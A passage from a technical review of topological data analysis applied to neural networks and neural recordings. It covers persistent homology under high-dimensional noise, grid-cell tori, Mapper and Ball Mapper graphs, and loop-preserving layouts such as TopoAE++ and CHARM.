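Hiraoka and colleagues studied the same failure mathematically. They kept the number of points and the true shape fixed and let the number of noisy coordinates grow without limit. In the Vietoris–Rips version, the births and deaths of holes move further and further from their true values, while their persistence stays bounded. The holes therefore look more and more like short-lived noise. The problem is even worse in the Čech version.

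Their result applies to data with more coordinates than points. This usually includes small clouds of language model activations, such as the 250-point clouds in *Tracking Representation Dynamics in Large Language Models with Persistent Homology*.

As a remedy, they suggest normalised PCA, which keeps the first few principal components and rescales them to equal variance. They prove that the error in the diagram then stays bounded as the number of dimensions increases, though it can still be large. They also show that noise dominates the compressed points when the sample is small. The user must know how many components contain the true shape. Damrich and colleagues found that the method matched effective resistance on the circle but did worse on the linked circles and the glasses, and that the rescaling gave no consistent benefit.

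Sansford, Whiteley and Rubin-Delanchy (2025), in *How high is 'high'?*, reach a more optimistic conclusion from different assumptions. In their model, every new coordinate adds information about the shape as well as noise. Random errors then average out, and the shape becomes clearer as the number of coordinates grows. Their condition concerns the quantity

tr(Σ) / ‖Σ‖

which is the total variance divided by the variance in the most variable direction. It counts roughly how many directions share the variation. If it is much larger than the logarithm of the number of points, the persistence diagram can reveal the true holes. For 1,000 points, that logarithm is only about 7. In their example, a closed curve was hard to recognise with 3 coordinates and clear with 20.

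The two results are compatible because Hiraoka and colleagues keep the size of the signal fixed while the noise accumulates, whereas Sansford and colleagues let both grow together. Tilting a circle so that it touches every coordinate does not strengthen the signal, because the radius stays the same. Damrich and colleagues rotated their circle at random in this way, and straight-line distance still failed. For a neural network, the outcome depends on whether its many units each add new information about a quantity such as the day of the week or mostly add unrelated variation.

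### Other ways to resist noise

*Topological data analysis using persistent discrete homology* (2025) changes how the program fills gaps. The Vietoris–Rips construction fills only triangles, but noise also produces many accidental four-sided loops. Filling these too made the method more resistant to noise, particularly for data whose dissimilarities do not behave like ordinary distances. Filling loops of up to five sides worked about as well but took longer, and filling six-sided loops destroyed too much of the real structure.

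This change is separate from the choice of distance, so in principle a researcher could combine it with effective resistance.

*Recovering the Euclidean Geometry of High-Dimensional Data Under Heterogeneous Noise* (2025) instead aims to correct the noisy distances. This is difficult because noise does not change every distance by the same amount. For the 50-dimensional circle, subtracting 6.25 from every squared distance would make the averages right, but the squared distance between two immediate neighbours would still vary randomly by about 1.25 either way.

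### The torus in the brains of rats

One of the best-supported results of persistent homology comes from neuroscience. Grid cells are neurons that help an animal track its location. Each cell fires when the animal is at any of many places on the floor that form a hexagonal pattern. Within a group of cells called a module, the patterns have the same spacing and orientation but are shifted relative to one another. A long-standing theory predicts that the joint activity of a module lies on a torus, because the pattern repeats in two directions.

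Gardner, Hermansen and colleagues (2022), in *Toroidal topology of population activity in grid cells*, tested this with recordings from six modules in three rats. They treated each moment as a point, with one coordinate for the firing rate of each cell, and processed the points as follows:

1. They kept the 15,000 moments with the most activity and projected them onto six principal components.
2. They reduced these to 1,200 points, favouring points with strong connections to their neighbours.
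3. They gave each pair of points a UMAP-style neighbour weight w and used −log w as the distance, so that strongly connected points were close together.
4. They ran persistent homology on these distances.

This uses UMAP's first stage without its second, so it involves no layout.

While the rats searched for food in an open box, each of the six modules had four long bars, one for a single connected piece, two for loops and one for a void. These are the Betti numbers of a torus, (1, 2, 1). The researchers calculated modulo 47, which rules out a Klein bottle, because a Klein bottle has these Betti numbers only modulo 2.

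To check that the bars had not arisen by chance, Gardner and colleagues shifted each cell's activity in time by a different random amount. This keeps each cell's own firing pattern but destroys the coordination between cells. They repeated the analysis on 1,000 shuffled versions, and the real bars for the loops and the void were longer than any from the shuffled data. The preprocessing alone therefore does not create the torus. The researchers call the test a heuristic because the statistics of barcodes are not yet well established.

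They also used the two loops to assign each moment a pair of angles, and thus a position on the torus. In five of the six modules, this position predicted the cells' firing in the open box better than the rat's physical location did. The torus was still present during REM sleep in five of the six modules, and during slow-wave sleep in four. Betti numbers alone could not have provided this support, because they do not connect the shape to what the cells do.

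The analysis can miss a torus when it has too few cells or mixes cells with different roles. In one module, with only 72 usable cells, it found no torus in either stage of sleep. In another, it found no torus in slow-wave sleep when it included all 111 cells, but found one when the researchers used only the 69 that fired in bursts.

Preprocessing probably helped a great deal in detecting the torus. In Damrich and colleagues' benchmark, UMAP-style distances on their own were only modestly better than straight-line distances for the noisy circle. Gardner and colleagues report that they had to reduce the number of dimensions to demonstrate the torus firmly. They chose six components partly because the two loops stood out most clearly with six, which favours a positive result, but the other components also carried little information about location.

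A three-dimensional UMAP picture of one module, made with 5,000 neighbours per point instead of the usual 15 or so, also looked like a torus. But in a later analysis of one of these rats, *Uncovering 2-D toroidal representations in grid cell ensemble activity during 1-D behavior*, UMAP produced an unrecognisable shape from a mixture of 483 grid cells. The researchers then isolated a group of cells that respond to both location and head direction, reduced the group's activity to eight dimensions and used persistent homology to find three loops, the number expected if two represent location and one represents direction.

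Other researchers have since reached compatible results. *Speed modulations in grid cell information geometry* describes the topology as "possibly toroidal" after fitting a smooth surface to grid-cell activity. Sansford and colleagues reanalysed the recordings by Gardner and colleagues and found evidence that distances along the torus match distances on the floor. Persistent homology alone cannot establish that match, because stretching a torus unevenly does not change its holes.

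## How do Mapper graphs show loops in activations?

Persistent homology counts the loops in a point cloud and measures the range of scales over which each one lasts, but it does not give an overview that a person can browse. Mapper condenses the cloud into a graph whose nodes are groups of similar points. A loop in the data can appear as a ring of nodes, and a researcher can check which inputs each node contains. Singh, Mémoli and Carlsson introduced the method in *Topological Methods for the Analysis of High Dimensional Data Sets* (2007).

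### How Mapper builds its graph

1. The user chooses a lens, a function that gives each point a number, such as its distance from some fixed point.
2. The program covers the range of the lens with overlapping intervals.
3. For each interval, it takes the points whose lens values fall inside and clusters them by their distances in the original space. Each cluster becomes a node.
4. It joins two nodes with an edge if their clusters share at least one point.

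Mapper connects two clusters with an edge when they share a point, which is possible only because the intervals overlap.

Two points with the same lens value can be far apart in activation space, and the third step puts them in different nodes. Unlike an activation atlas, a Mapper graph has no fixed positions. Software spreads the nodes over the page to make the graph readable, but only the nodes and edges carry information.

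### A noisy circle in three slices

Rathore and colleagues explain the method with points scattered around a circle. The lens is the distance from the lowest point, and three intervals cover its range with an overlap of 30 per cent. If the circle has radius 1 and we ignore the noise, the lens runs from 0 to 2 and each interval is 0.83 long.

| Interval | Points inside it | Clusters |
|---|---|---|
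| 0 to 0.83 | An arc around the bottom | 1 |
| 0.58 to 1.42 | One arc on the left, one on the right | 2 |
| 1.17 to 2 | An arc around the top | 1 |

The top and bottom arcs each share points with both the left and right arcs, so the graph has four nodes and four edges. This gives β1 = 4 − 4 + 1 = 1, the correct number of loops.

Whether the loop appears depends on all the settings. With only two intervals, the bottom and top arcs overlap on both sides of the circle. Mapper still draws only one edge between their two nodes, so the loop disappears. A loop must span at least three intervals to show up reliably.

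Whether the graph shows the loop also depends on the clustering. In the middle interval, the left and right arcs come within 1.12 of each other. If the clustering program merges points up to 1.2 apart, the two arcs become one node, and the graph is a chain of three nodes with no loop.

Too much overlap causes a different error. At 60 per cent, the bottom and top arcs also share points, which adds a fifth edge and gives the graph two loops. Filling in a triangle wherever three clusters share a point does not fix this, because it removes both loops.

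### The loops in TopoAct

Rathore and colleagues built TopoAct, an interactive program for browsing Mapper graphs of activations. They mainly studied InceptionV1, the image network used for the first activation atlas. They ran 300 images from each of 1,000 classes through it and picked one random patch per image, which gave 300,000 activation vectors for each of nine layers.

Their lens was the length of the activation vector, which roughly measures how strongly the layer responds. They divided its range into 70 equal intervals with an overlap of 20, 30 or 50 per cent. They clustered the points with DBSCAN, which links points in dense regions and discards isolated ones. A point counts as being in a dense region if there are at least five points within a distance ε of it. For each overlap, they made one graph with ε set to 1,000 for every layer and another with a value chosen for each layer,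 between 260 and 1,750. This gave six graphs per layer. For each node, they synthesised an image from the average of its activation vectors.

In layer 4d, they found a ring of six clusters made up mostly of dogs and foxes. In order around the ring, the images appear to show fur on the body, fur around the nose, ears in two neighbouring clusters, an unclear mixture, and eyes and noses. The unclear cluster also contains Siamese cats and hogs.

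A second ring of six clusters, in layer 5a, consists mostly of birds. The clusters along the top show the left side of a bird's face, with colours that change from red to blue to brown. The clusters along the bottom less clearly show bodies, legs and feathers. One of these bottom clusters mixes partridges and grouse with leopards and jaguars, apparently because their textures are similar.

These two rings differ from a ring of weekdays, where position on the loop represents a cyclic quantity. Nothing suggests that body parts of dogs have a natural circular order. Both dog rings come from graphs with 30 per cent overlap, where only clusters from adjacent intervals can share points. Each edge therefore links clusters one interval apart, so a ring of six nodes can span at most four of the 70 intervals, or about 6 per cent of the range of vector lengths. Within that narrow band, the activations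 split into groups that rejoin at slightly larger or smaller lengths.

### Which structures did the researchers check?

Rathore and colleagues tested one split more thoroughly. In layer 4c, a node of 381 activation vectors splits into one branch of animal legs and another of human faces. When they highlighted the vectors from both branches in t-SNE and UMAP layouts of the same layer, the points were scattered across the whole layout, and neither layout showed a split.

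The researchers then applied PCA to only the points in the two branches, and these points spread out in two distinct directions. PCA on all 300,000 points showed no such pattern. As a further check, they drew the smallest box in activation space that contained the branches, found about 86,000 neighbouring points inside it, and applied PCA to those. The points from the branches formed clusters separate from their neighbours, and the researchers concluded that the branching was real.

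This is reasonable evidence that the leg and face activations form distinct groups. It is weaker evidence for the branching, because DBSCAN had already selected these points for being close together, so some separation was likely. The box also held more than a quarter of the data, so it was not very local.

The researchers made a similar PCA plot for a branch that separates wheels from tyre treads, but they report no such test for either loop. The evidence for the loops is a ring in the graph and a plausible series of images. They show each loop at one setting (the common ε for the mammals and the layer's own ε for the birds) and do not report whether it appears at the others. In layer 4d, the two values of ε were 1,000 and 980, so a mammal loop that appeared at only one of them would be very fragile. Computing persistent homology on the activations in the six clusters would be a more direct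 test.

Rathore and colleagues acknowledge that their results may depend on the choice of images and patches. They also warn of confirmation bias, because users can adjust the settings until the graph shows what they hoped to find.

### Loops that the lens hides

Mapper can miss even a perfect circle when its lens is vector length. If the circle is centred on the origin, all its points have the same length and fall into the same interval. Because the points form one connected ring, clustering groups them into a single node, and the graph shows no loop.

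Noise does not solve this problem. It thickens the circle into a band, which narrow intervals cut into thin rings, one inside another. Each ring is still one cluster, so the graph is a chain. Singh and colleagues give a similar example with a flat plane and a lens that depends only on the distance from the centre. Some slices are complete rings, but the graph is four nodes in a row.

This can also happen when the circle is not centred on the origin. For example, every point of the circle (cos θ, sin θ, 5) has length √26. The length varies only if the centre moves sideways, within the circle's plane. If a circle of radius 1 centred on the origin moves sideways by 0.1, its points have lengths from 0.9 to 1.1, and Mapper can then show the loop if the intervals are narrow enough.

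Some other popular lenses have the same weakness. *Statistical analysis and parameter selection for Mapper* (Carrière, Michel and Oudot, 2017) lists eccentricity as one of the two most common choices. Eccentricity is the distance from a point to the point furthest from it, which is 2 everywhere on a circle of radius 1. The other common choice, a principal component, works if its direction lies in the circle's plane.

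The general rule comes from the Reeb graph, which Mapper approximates as its intervals become very narrow. In a Reeb graph, all the points of a shape with the same lens value form a set, and each connected piece of that set shrinks to a single point. Carrière and Oudot (2015), in *Structure and Stability of the 1-Dimensional Mapper*, worked out which holes survive. For example, if a torus stands upright like a car tyre and the lens is height, a horizontal slice through the middle cuts the tube in two places, giving two circles that each shrink to a point. The Reeb graph keeps the loop that runs the long way round the tyre and loses the one around the tube. It also loses the void inside the tube, as Reeb graphs lose voids in every shape.

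Singh and colleagues suggest using two or more lenses at once to detect voids. The program then covers the lens values with overlapping rectangles or boxes instead of intervals, and fills in triangles and tetrahedra where several clusters share points.

### Loops that are not in the data

If Mapper had the whole shape instead of a sample, its graph could miss loops but not add false ones, because Carrière and Oudot proved that the graph's features are then a subset of the Reeb graph's. With a finite sample, Mapper can also add false loops. Suppose points fill a long solid strip and Mapper slices it crosswise. If a chance gap splits one slice into two clusters while the slices on either side stay whole, those four clusters form a loop in the graph, although the strip has no hole. Such gaps are more common in narrower slices because they contain fewer points.

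Sen, Singh and Tiwari (2026), in *A Three Axis Evaluation Framework for Mapper Algorithms*, measured this effect on about 2,100 points from a Swiss roll with a rectangular hole cut in it. With their lens, the correct graph has one loop. They compared standard Mapper with F-mapper, a version that uses fuzzy clustering to set its intervals.

| Number of intervals | Loops, standard Mapper | Loops, F-mapper |
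|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1 | 1 |
| 12 | 1 | 3 |
| 24 | 26 | 11 |
| 28 | 28 | 6 |
| 32 | 26 | 4 |
| 40 | 18 | 2 |

F-mapper produced fewer false loops at high resolution, but partly by breaking the data apart. With 28 intervals, its graph had 39 separate pieces. Combining several runs also left false loops. An ensemble method that merges the ten runs with the best-separated clusters kept the Swiss roll in one piece but settled at about 27 loops, and it produced more than 40 for a noisy circle.

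TopoAct used 70 intervals, but it also had far more data. Each interval would have held more than 5,000 of its 300,000 points if they had been evenly spread, but they were not. In the supplement to their paper, Rathore and colleagues show that vector lengths follow a bell-shaped distribution with long tails, and report that some clusters held thousands of vectors and others only a handful. They suggest using intervals that each contain about the same number of points, but leave this for future work.

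### Can theory choose the settings?

Singh and colleagues proposed varying the width of the intervals and trusting the features that persist. Carrière and colleagues agree that loops which suddenly appear and vanish as the settings change are artefacts of the slicing, but they object that picking a stable-looking range by eye gives no statistical guarantee.

They instead derived Mapper's settings from the data, and proved that Mapper then estimates the Reeb graph about as well as any method can. They also showed how to calculate confidence regions for individual loops. The proof assumes that the sample covers the underlying shape well. Rathore and colleagues considered this approach for TopoAct but could not verify that activation vectors meet its assumptions or that 300,000 vectors were enough.

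The confidence regions that had been proven valid were also too wide to interpret at the sample sizes in the 2017 experiments, according to *Building confidence regions for Reeb graphs using the interleaving distance* (Pegoraro, Conforti and Carrière, 2026). The experiments used a resampling method instead, and it is not yet known whether that method is valid for Mapper.

Pegoraro and colleagues first join all sample points at most 2δ apart, where δ is large enough that every point of the true shape lies within δ of a sample point. They then extend the lens along the edges and compute the Reeb graph of the result. The possible error grows with δ, so a loop counts as significant only if it spans a wide enough range of lens values. They use Mapper only to simplify the graph for display, so the statistical claims do not depend on this step.

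This is a better basis for claims about loops, but the guarantee only concerns the Reeb graph, so it doesn't help recover loops that the lens hides. It also assumes that the samples lie on the shape itself. Noise can easily break this assumption in activation space, as it does for the noisy circle in 50 dimensions.

### Ball Mapper

Dłotko (2019), in *Ball mapper*, removed the lens. The user chooses a radius ε. The program picks a data point as a centre and covers every point within ε of it with a ball, then picks a new centre from the uncovered points, until none are left. Each ball becomes a node, and two nodes get an edge if their balls share a data point. *A Comprehensive Review of the Mapper Algorithm, a Topological Data Analysis Technique* (2025) names having only one setting, ε, as the method's main advantage.

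For example, if the data are the twelve hour marks on a clock face of radius 1 and ε is 0.6, each ball contains its centre and the two neighbouring hours. If the program picks 12, 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 as centres, each ball shares one hour with the next, so the graph is a ring of six nodes. The position of the origin doesn't affect this result, so Ball Mapper can find the circle that a length lens misses.

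But if the program picks 12, 3, 6 and 9, these four balls cover every hour without sharing any, so the graph is four separate nodes. The order in which the program goes through the data can therefore decide whether a loop appears. For this reason, *Mapper-type algorithms for complex data and relations* (2021) recommends running both Mapper and Ball Mapper with a range of settings and with the data in different orders.

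The radius, ε, matters at least as much. On 1,000 points from a noisy circle, Sen and colleagues counted 63 loops at ε = 0.1, one at 0.2 and 16 at 0.35. On 1,797 handwritten digits with 64 coordinates each, they counted 11,054 loops.

Part of the excess arises because they counted loops using only the nodes and edges, so three balls that share a point add a loop even though there is no hole between them. Five balls sharing one point form the complete graph K5, which has six independent loops, while the filled-in shape has none. Many overlapping balls can produce thousands of such loops, and there is no simple way to pick out a real one from the graph.

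Ball Mapper has a stability theorem, proved by Dłotko and cited by Sen and colleagues. If every point of each of two clouds lies within δ of the other cloud, the holes in one cloud's covering at radius ε correspond to holes in the other's at radii up to 3ε + 2δ. But stability does not make the loop count correct. In Sen and colleagues' tests on the Swiss roll, which has no loops, Ball Mapper consistently produced hundreds of them, although they varied less between resamples than those of standard Mapper. *Exact and Approximate Range Queries in Ball Mapper* (2026) treats the graph as a descriptive summary of which balls overlap, with no guarantee that it recovers the holes of the underlying shape.

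### Circles in the weights of VGG16

Some of the clearest loops in Mapper graphs come from a network's weights instead of its activations. VGG16 is an image network with 13 convolutional layers, whose units apply 3 × 3 grids of weights to small patches of their input. *Exposition and Interpretation of the Topology of Neural Networks* (2018) treats each grid as a point with nine coordinates, keeps only the grids in dense regions of each layer, and builds a Mapper graph from them. The first layer has 192 grids, too few to show a clear structure.

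In layers 2 to 12, the main structure was the same circle of rotating dark-to-light gradients that Carlsson and colleagues had found in patches of photographs. *Topological Approaches to Deep Learning* (2018), a companion paper, describes the first two layers as exactly this circle and the later layers as more complex. "First two" probably means the first two layers with enough grids. The layer 4 graph, for example, also includes grids that detect a horizontal line on a dark background, and the layer 5 graph adds a white bull's-eye and two crossing lines.

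The circle also appeared during the training of a smaller network. The first layer's weights were nearly random after 100 training steps and formed a recognisable circle after 200. The circle later began to break down.

This evidence is stronger than the evidence for the loops in TopoAct. The circle matches one already known from photographs, and the companion paper supplements its Mapper graph of a smaller network's first layer with persistent homology. Noise is also less of a problem with nine coordinates than with several hundred. But in most layers the graph describes only the densest 30 per cent of the grids, which limits the claim. A circle of weights means that a layer has edge detectors at every angle, but it does not by itself show that the layer's activations form a circle.

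The 2023 survey *Topological Data Analysis for Neural Network Analysis* reports that more powerful networks seemed to learn simpler structures in their first layers, and that this simplicity may correlate with performance on new images.

### Graphs of language model features

In their 2025 post *Topological Data Analysis and Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gunnar Carlsson and colleagues at BluelightAI, a company that sells Mapper software, argue that Mapper reveals little about a language model's raw weights or activations. They instead applied it to features from an SAE that OpenAI trained on GPT-2-small, comparing the features by the cosine of the angle between them. Each node in the resulting graph is a group of similar features.

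The post presents two parts of the graph. One is a three-step progression from phrases such as "attributed to", through words such as "connect" and "link", to phrases such as "in conjunction with". The other is a Y-shape. Neither is a loop, although the post cites the circles of weekdays and months that Engels and colleagues found as a reason to look for such shapes.

A graph of features could still miss those circles. If many features tile a circle, they may form a ring in the graph. But if a few features span the plane of the circle, they are too few points to form a ring. The result also depends on how one compares the features. In a comment below the post, one of the researchers shared a notebook that compares the features' directions instead of how they occur together in text, and noted that its graphs look somewhat different.

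BluelightAI has since applied topological graphs to two small Qwen3 models, using features from cross-layer transcoders, which are similar to SAEs but span several layers. The company presents the graphs as a way to find groups of related features and reports no loops.

*Visual Exploration of Feature Relationships in Sparse Autoencoders with Curated Concepts* (Yan, Liu and colleagues, NeurIPS workshop, 2025) presents a tool that shows a UMAP layout and a Ball Mapper graph side by side. It uses SAE features from Google's language model Gemma-2-2b, about 65,000 in each of 26 layers. The user supplies a list of concepts, such as foods and animals, and the tool selects the features whose written explanations match them.

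Comparing the Ball Mapper graph with the UMAP layout helps reveal errors in the layout. In one example, a single Ball Mapper node contained three features related to music albums. Two of them were nearest neighbours in the original space, but UMAP had distorted the distance between them. In the middle layers, UMAP showed two large clusters where Ball Mapper showed several smaller ones. That difference may partly reflect the tool's default settings, which shrink the balls until no node holds more than five features.

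Yan and colleagues also found a node with features for sugar, honey and bees, which connects the foods to the animals, and a path of overlapping balls between mathematics and computer science. They report clusters and paths but no loops. One view of the Ball Mapper graph places each node at the average UMAP position of its features, so it can repeat the UMAP layout's tears and collapses. A second view arranges the nodes by their edges alone, so it is safer for checking whether a ring in the UMAP layout also appears in the graph.

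## Can a flat map be made to keep loops?

Since the scores behind PCA, t-SNE and UMAP ignore whether a loop stays closed, an obvious remedy is to add a term that depends on it. Vandaele, Kang and colleagues (2021), in *Topologically Regularized Data Embeddings*, write the combined score as

total score = projection score + λ × topological term

where λ sets the weight of the new term. The term can get its target in two ways. It can compare the holes in the layout with the holes in the original data, or the user can state in advance which holes the layout should have.

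### How to differentiate a persistence diagram

Projection programs often improve a layout in small steps, so they have to calculate how the score changes when a point moves slightly. This is possible even for a hole, which is either there or not, because its birth and death are distances between particular points, and those change smoothly.

Take four points at the corners of a rough square, with every side shorter than both diagonals. As the joining distance r grows, the loop appears when r reaches the longest side. It disappears when r reaches the shorter diagonal, which completes two triangles that fill the square. Therefore

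persistence = shorter diagonal − longest side

To make the loop more prominent, the program moves the ends of that diagonal apart and the ends of that side together. If another side then becomes the longest, the program shortens that one instead. This switch makes the slope of the function being minimised jump, but standard methods exist for such functions.

In a larger cloud, each loop's birth and death still depend on one edge and one triangle, so each step moves only a few points. As a result, when Vandaele and colleagues asked for two clusters, the program moved a single point away from the others, which counts as two pieces. They got two larger clusters by computing the term on a random tenth of the points at each step.

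### Topological Autoencoders and RTD-AE

Moor, Horn, Rieck and Borgwardt introduced Topological Autoencoders in 2020. *Topological Autoencoders++* (Clémot, Digne and Tierny, 2025) analyses the method and extends it to loops. An autoencoder is a pair of networks, an encoder that gives each data point a position on the flat map and a decoder that tries to rebuild the original point from that position. Training an autoencoder normally reduces only the rebuilding error, but training a topological autoencoder also reduces a topological term.

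That term uses the minimum spanning tree, the set of edges that connects all the points with the smallest total length. These are the edges that merge separate pieces as r grows. The term is

Σ (length in data − length on page)², over the edges of the data's tree

\+ Σ (length on page − length in data)², over the edges of the layout's tree

The first sum keeps the important edges at their original length. The second pushes apart points that are too close together in the layout. Clémot and colleagues proved that when the term is zero, pieces merge at the same distances in the data and in the layout. A tree can always be drawn flat without its edges crossing, so crossings don't prevent this.

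But a tree has no loops, so this term can be zero even when the map loses a loop. Suppose we cut the clock face between 12 and 1 and lay the hours out in a line with the same spacing. The 11 edges of the tree keep their lengths, so the term is zero. The reconstruction error can also stay low, since the decoder can learn to rebuild the circle from positions along a line.

In 2023, researchers at the Russian institutes Skoltech and AIRI presented RTD-AE, an autoencoder with a loss term that measures the overall topological difference between the data and the layout. According to Skoltech's *Visualization reveals data structure to drive scientific discoveries, customer analytics, and more* (2023), the layout is guaranteed to have the shape of the data if this term reaches zero. No flat layout of a sphere can meet that condition. The announcement shows a scan of a mammoth skeleton flattened by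 six methods and reports that RTD-AE did best on measures of the points' relative positions. But Clémot and colleagues group it with methods that in practice have focused on connected pieces, and say they know of no reported experiments with these methods on loops or voids.

### What TopoAE++ adds

The simplest way to extend Topological Autoencoders would be to also compare the lengths of the edges at which loops appear and fill in. Clémot and colleagues show with two hexagons that this is not enough. Both have sides of length 1, but one is flat and the other has a corner folded out of the plane. The flat hexagon's loop fills in at 1.82 and the folded one's at 1.73. Yet each edge that sets a birth or death in either hexagon has the same length in both, so the extended loss term is zero despite this difference.

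TopoAE++, released in February 2025, preserves more edges. For each loop in the data, it finds a set of triangles that fills the loop at its death, and it tries to keep the length of every edge in those triangles. This preserves the loop's shape as well as its birth and death. The second sum still covers the edges at which the layout's pieces merge and its loops appear or fill in, so it penalises loops that exist only in the layout. On three data sets, the new term matched the loops 48 per cent better on average than the simple extension.

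No one has proved that a low score guarantees the right loops, though Clémot and colleagues have not found a counterexample. Training can also get stuck in a poor layout, so they ran the program ten times from random starts and kept the run whose loops matched best.

The program must find the layout's loops again at each of 1,000 training steps. Clémot and colleagues wrote an algorithm for flat point clouds that does this about 100 times faster than an earlier specialised program. They have no similarly fast method for the original data, where finding the loops of about 50,000 points uses up 64 gigabytes of memory.

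### How well TopoAE++ keeps loops

One test used 300 points along the edges of a tetrahedron, which form the graph K4 with its three loops. t-SNE and UMAP broke the loops apart, while TopoAE++ drew all three without crossings. Another test used 500 points along the edges of K5, which no method can draw on a flat page without a crossing, and TopoAE++ failed there too.

The other data sets with loops were a twisted ellipse, 72 photographs of a rubber duck taken from evenly spaced angles, 138 frames of a person running, and 243 simulated cells. In the table, loop mismatch is the difference between the persistence diagrams of the data and the layout, and distance error is the typical error in the distances between points. The units differ between data sets, so numbers are comparable only within a row.

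| Data | Loop mismatch, PCA | Loop mismatch, TopoAE++ | Distance error, PCA | Distance error, TopoAE++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twisted ellipse | 1.1 | 0.0017 | 0.22 | 0.78 |
| K4 | 0.27 | 0.024 | 0.27 | 0.34 |
| K5 | 0.28 | 0.080 | 0.31 | 0.34 |
| Rubber duck | 12 | 0.016 | 2.9 | 19 |
| Running person | 2,100 | 12 | 24 | 29 |
| Simulated cells | 3,000 | 860 | 31 | 150 |

TopoAE++ matched the loops better than PCA in all six tests but distorted distances more. Multidimensional scaling (MDS), which tries to preserve every distance, had a lower distance error than PCA in all six.

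Some of this distortion is unavoidable. The duck has a similar outline from the front and the back, so those photographs are close together in the original space although they are half a turn apart. The ring is therefore folded there, and unfolding it on the page moves these points apart. A reader can trust the order of the photographs around such a ring more than the distances across it.

A layout can have a low loop mismatch and still be unfaithful to the data. Clémot and colleagues also tested a rival method that reduces the mismatch directly. On K5, this method drew six loops with the right births and deaths, so its mismatch was only 0.0022, but the loops ran through the wrong points. A persistence diagram does not record which points form a loop, so a program can match the diagram without drawing the loops in the data.

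TopoAE++ also depends on the loops that persistent homology finds in the original data. Clémot and colleagues used straight-line distances, so noise in many coordinates could hide a real loop or add false ones before training begins.

### Terms that create loops

The method of Vandaele and colleagues does not look for holes in the original data. The user chooses the shape, and to ask for one loop, the topological term is

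−(death − birth)

for the most persistent loop in the layout. The term rewards any prominent loop, whether or not the data contain one. Only the ordinary projection score ties the layout to the data.

This can help when the user already knows a loop exists. Vandaele and colleagues took 50 points from a circle of radius 1 and added noise in 500 dimensions. PCA showed only a faint hole. With the extra term, the hole was clear, and the layout also predicted the points' true positions better, explaining 85 per cent of the variance instead of 56 per cent.

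They then asked for shapes that the data did not have. Using a linear projection of the noisy circle, they asked for two loops and, in a separate test, a connected shape with three arms. The layouts changed slightly but still showed one circle.

They also tried to make UMAP show a loop in data from 154 cells whose development follows a branching path. After 100 rounds a loop had started to appear, and 1,000 rounds did not make it much more prominent. When they removed UMAP's own score, the false loop became much clearer. A larger λ also had a stronger effect on the shape. They did not try to produce a loop in the branching data with a linear projection, so the two experiments do not compare the methods directly.

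Vandaele and colleagues suggest that UMAP is more easily pushed into a false shape because it can move every point separately, whereas a linear projection moves them all by one formula. But using a single formula gives little protection when there are more coordinates than points. In the 50-point example, a suitable linear projection of the noise alone could arrange the points in a circle of radius about 1.1, slightly larger than the real one. The program did not produce the wrong shapes in this test, but it might with another data set or a larger λ.

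A second data set contains 264 cells at different stages of the cell cycle, with 6,812 coordinates each. Adding the loop term to PCA raised the persistence of the main loop in the layout from 13.4 to 49.7, while the reconstruction error rose only from 6.70 to 6.99. Vandaele and colleagues conclude that many layouts are almost equally good by the ordinary score, so a little noise can hide a real loop. By the same reasoning, a term that rewards loops could add a false one with little increase in error. In this case, the evidence for the loop comes from the biology of the cell cycle rather than from the layout.

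In a small sample, each activation vector has more coordinates than the sample has points. If a researcher adds a term that rewards loops to the map's objective and a loop appears, the map is not independent evidence that the network contains one.

### Circular coordinates

A researcher can also report a loop as a list of angles instead of drawing it. Vin de Silva, Dmitriy Morozov and Mikael Vejdemo-Johansson developed a method called circular coordinates, which uses a persistent loop to give every data point an angle. On the clock face it works as follows:

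1. Choose a scale r at which the loop exists. At r = 0.6, for example, each hour has an edge to the next.
2. Give each edge a whole number, so that the numbers add up to 0 around every filled triangle and to 1 around the loop. Here the edge from 12 to 1 can have the number 1 and all the others 0. In general, a close relative of persistent homology called persistent cohomology finds these numbers.
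3. Give each point i a number f(i) that spreads the jump as evenly as possible along the loop. If a(i→j) is the number on the edge from i to j, this means minimising

   Σ (a(i→j) + f(j) − f(i))²

The solution for hour h is f = h/12, which makes every term in brackets equal to 1/12.
4. The fractional part of f, multiplied by 360 degrees, gives the angle. Hour 3 gets 90 degrees, 6 gets 180 and 12 gets 0.

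The choice of the edge from 12 to 1 leaves no trace, because a jump of one whole turn does not change an angle.

The researcher can then colour the points by angle or compare the angles with a known quantity, such as the date. Each loop gives its own angle, so the method can handle several loops at once. A point on a torus gets two angles and a point on K5 gets six, although neither shape can be drawn flat without overlapping itself. Gardner and colleagues used this approach to place each moment of a rat's brain activity on a torus.

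The method gives an angle for any loop, including one caused by noise, so showing that the loop is real takes separate evidence. Equal differences in angle need not mean equal distances, because the angle changes more slowly where many edges run side by side, as they do in dense regions. The method gives no angle for a void, so a sphere gets no circular coordinates.

### How CHARM attaches holes to a map

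CHARM, the method by Li that attaches a list of holes to a flat map, came out in November 2026. It makes a record of each hole as follows:

1. It builds a neighbour graph, with 50 neighbours per point in Li's tests, and fills in its triangles and their higher-dimensional counterparts.
2. It merges neighbouring points where this cannot destroy a hole. For example, merging two adjacent corners of an empty square would leave a triangle, which the program would fill, so CHARM does not allow that merger.
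3. It measures distances in steps along the compressed graph. It then joins groups of points at growing distances and merges some of them further.
4. At each distance, it uses exact algebra to look for closed chains that do not surround something solid and are not combinations of chains it already has.
5. It records each chain, the distance at which the chain passed these tests, and how far the program could follow it. It also lists the original points in the groups that the chain passes through.

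The layout optimises a score like t-SNE's, with extra terms for longer distances and for the compressed graph. A final correction brings the layout's persistence diagrams closer to those of the data. CHARM then colours the points that belong to each record.

### What CHARM's guarantee covers

CHARM guarantees that the recorded hole exists in the compressed structure. The mergers in step 2 keep every hole in the filled-in neighbour graph, but later mergers only approximate how holes appear and disappear at larger distances.

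Li also proved when a record must correspond to a hole in the unmerged data. If distance means steps along the compressed graph, it is enough that the record lasts until r is more than nine times its starting value. For straight-line distances, the ratio has to exceed

(3 + ε/r₀)²

where ε is the largest disagreement between the straight-line distances and the rescaled step counts, and r₀ is the smallest distance considered. This is a demanding condition. A ring of seven groups, one for each weekday, would give a loop that starts at one step and is gone at three, so the guarantee would not reach back to the original distances.

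The guarantee does not cover the layout, which can still tear a loop or collapse a void. The coloured points also might not form a closed chain in the original space.

### How well CHARM works

Li tested CHARM on 22 data sets with 41,637 samples in total. Nine of the sets were real and 13 were artificial, and CHARM produced 957 records. For some artificial shapes, the correct numbers of loops and voids are known:

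| Shape | Correct loops, voids | Recorded loops, voids |
|---|---|---|
| Sphere | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |
| Two separate spheres | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |
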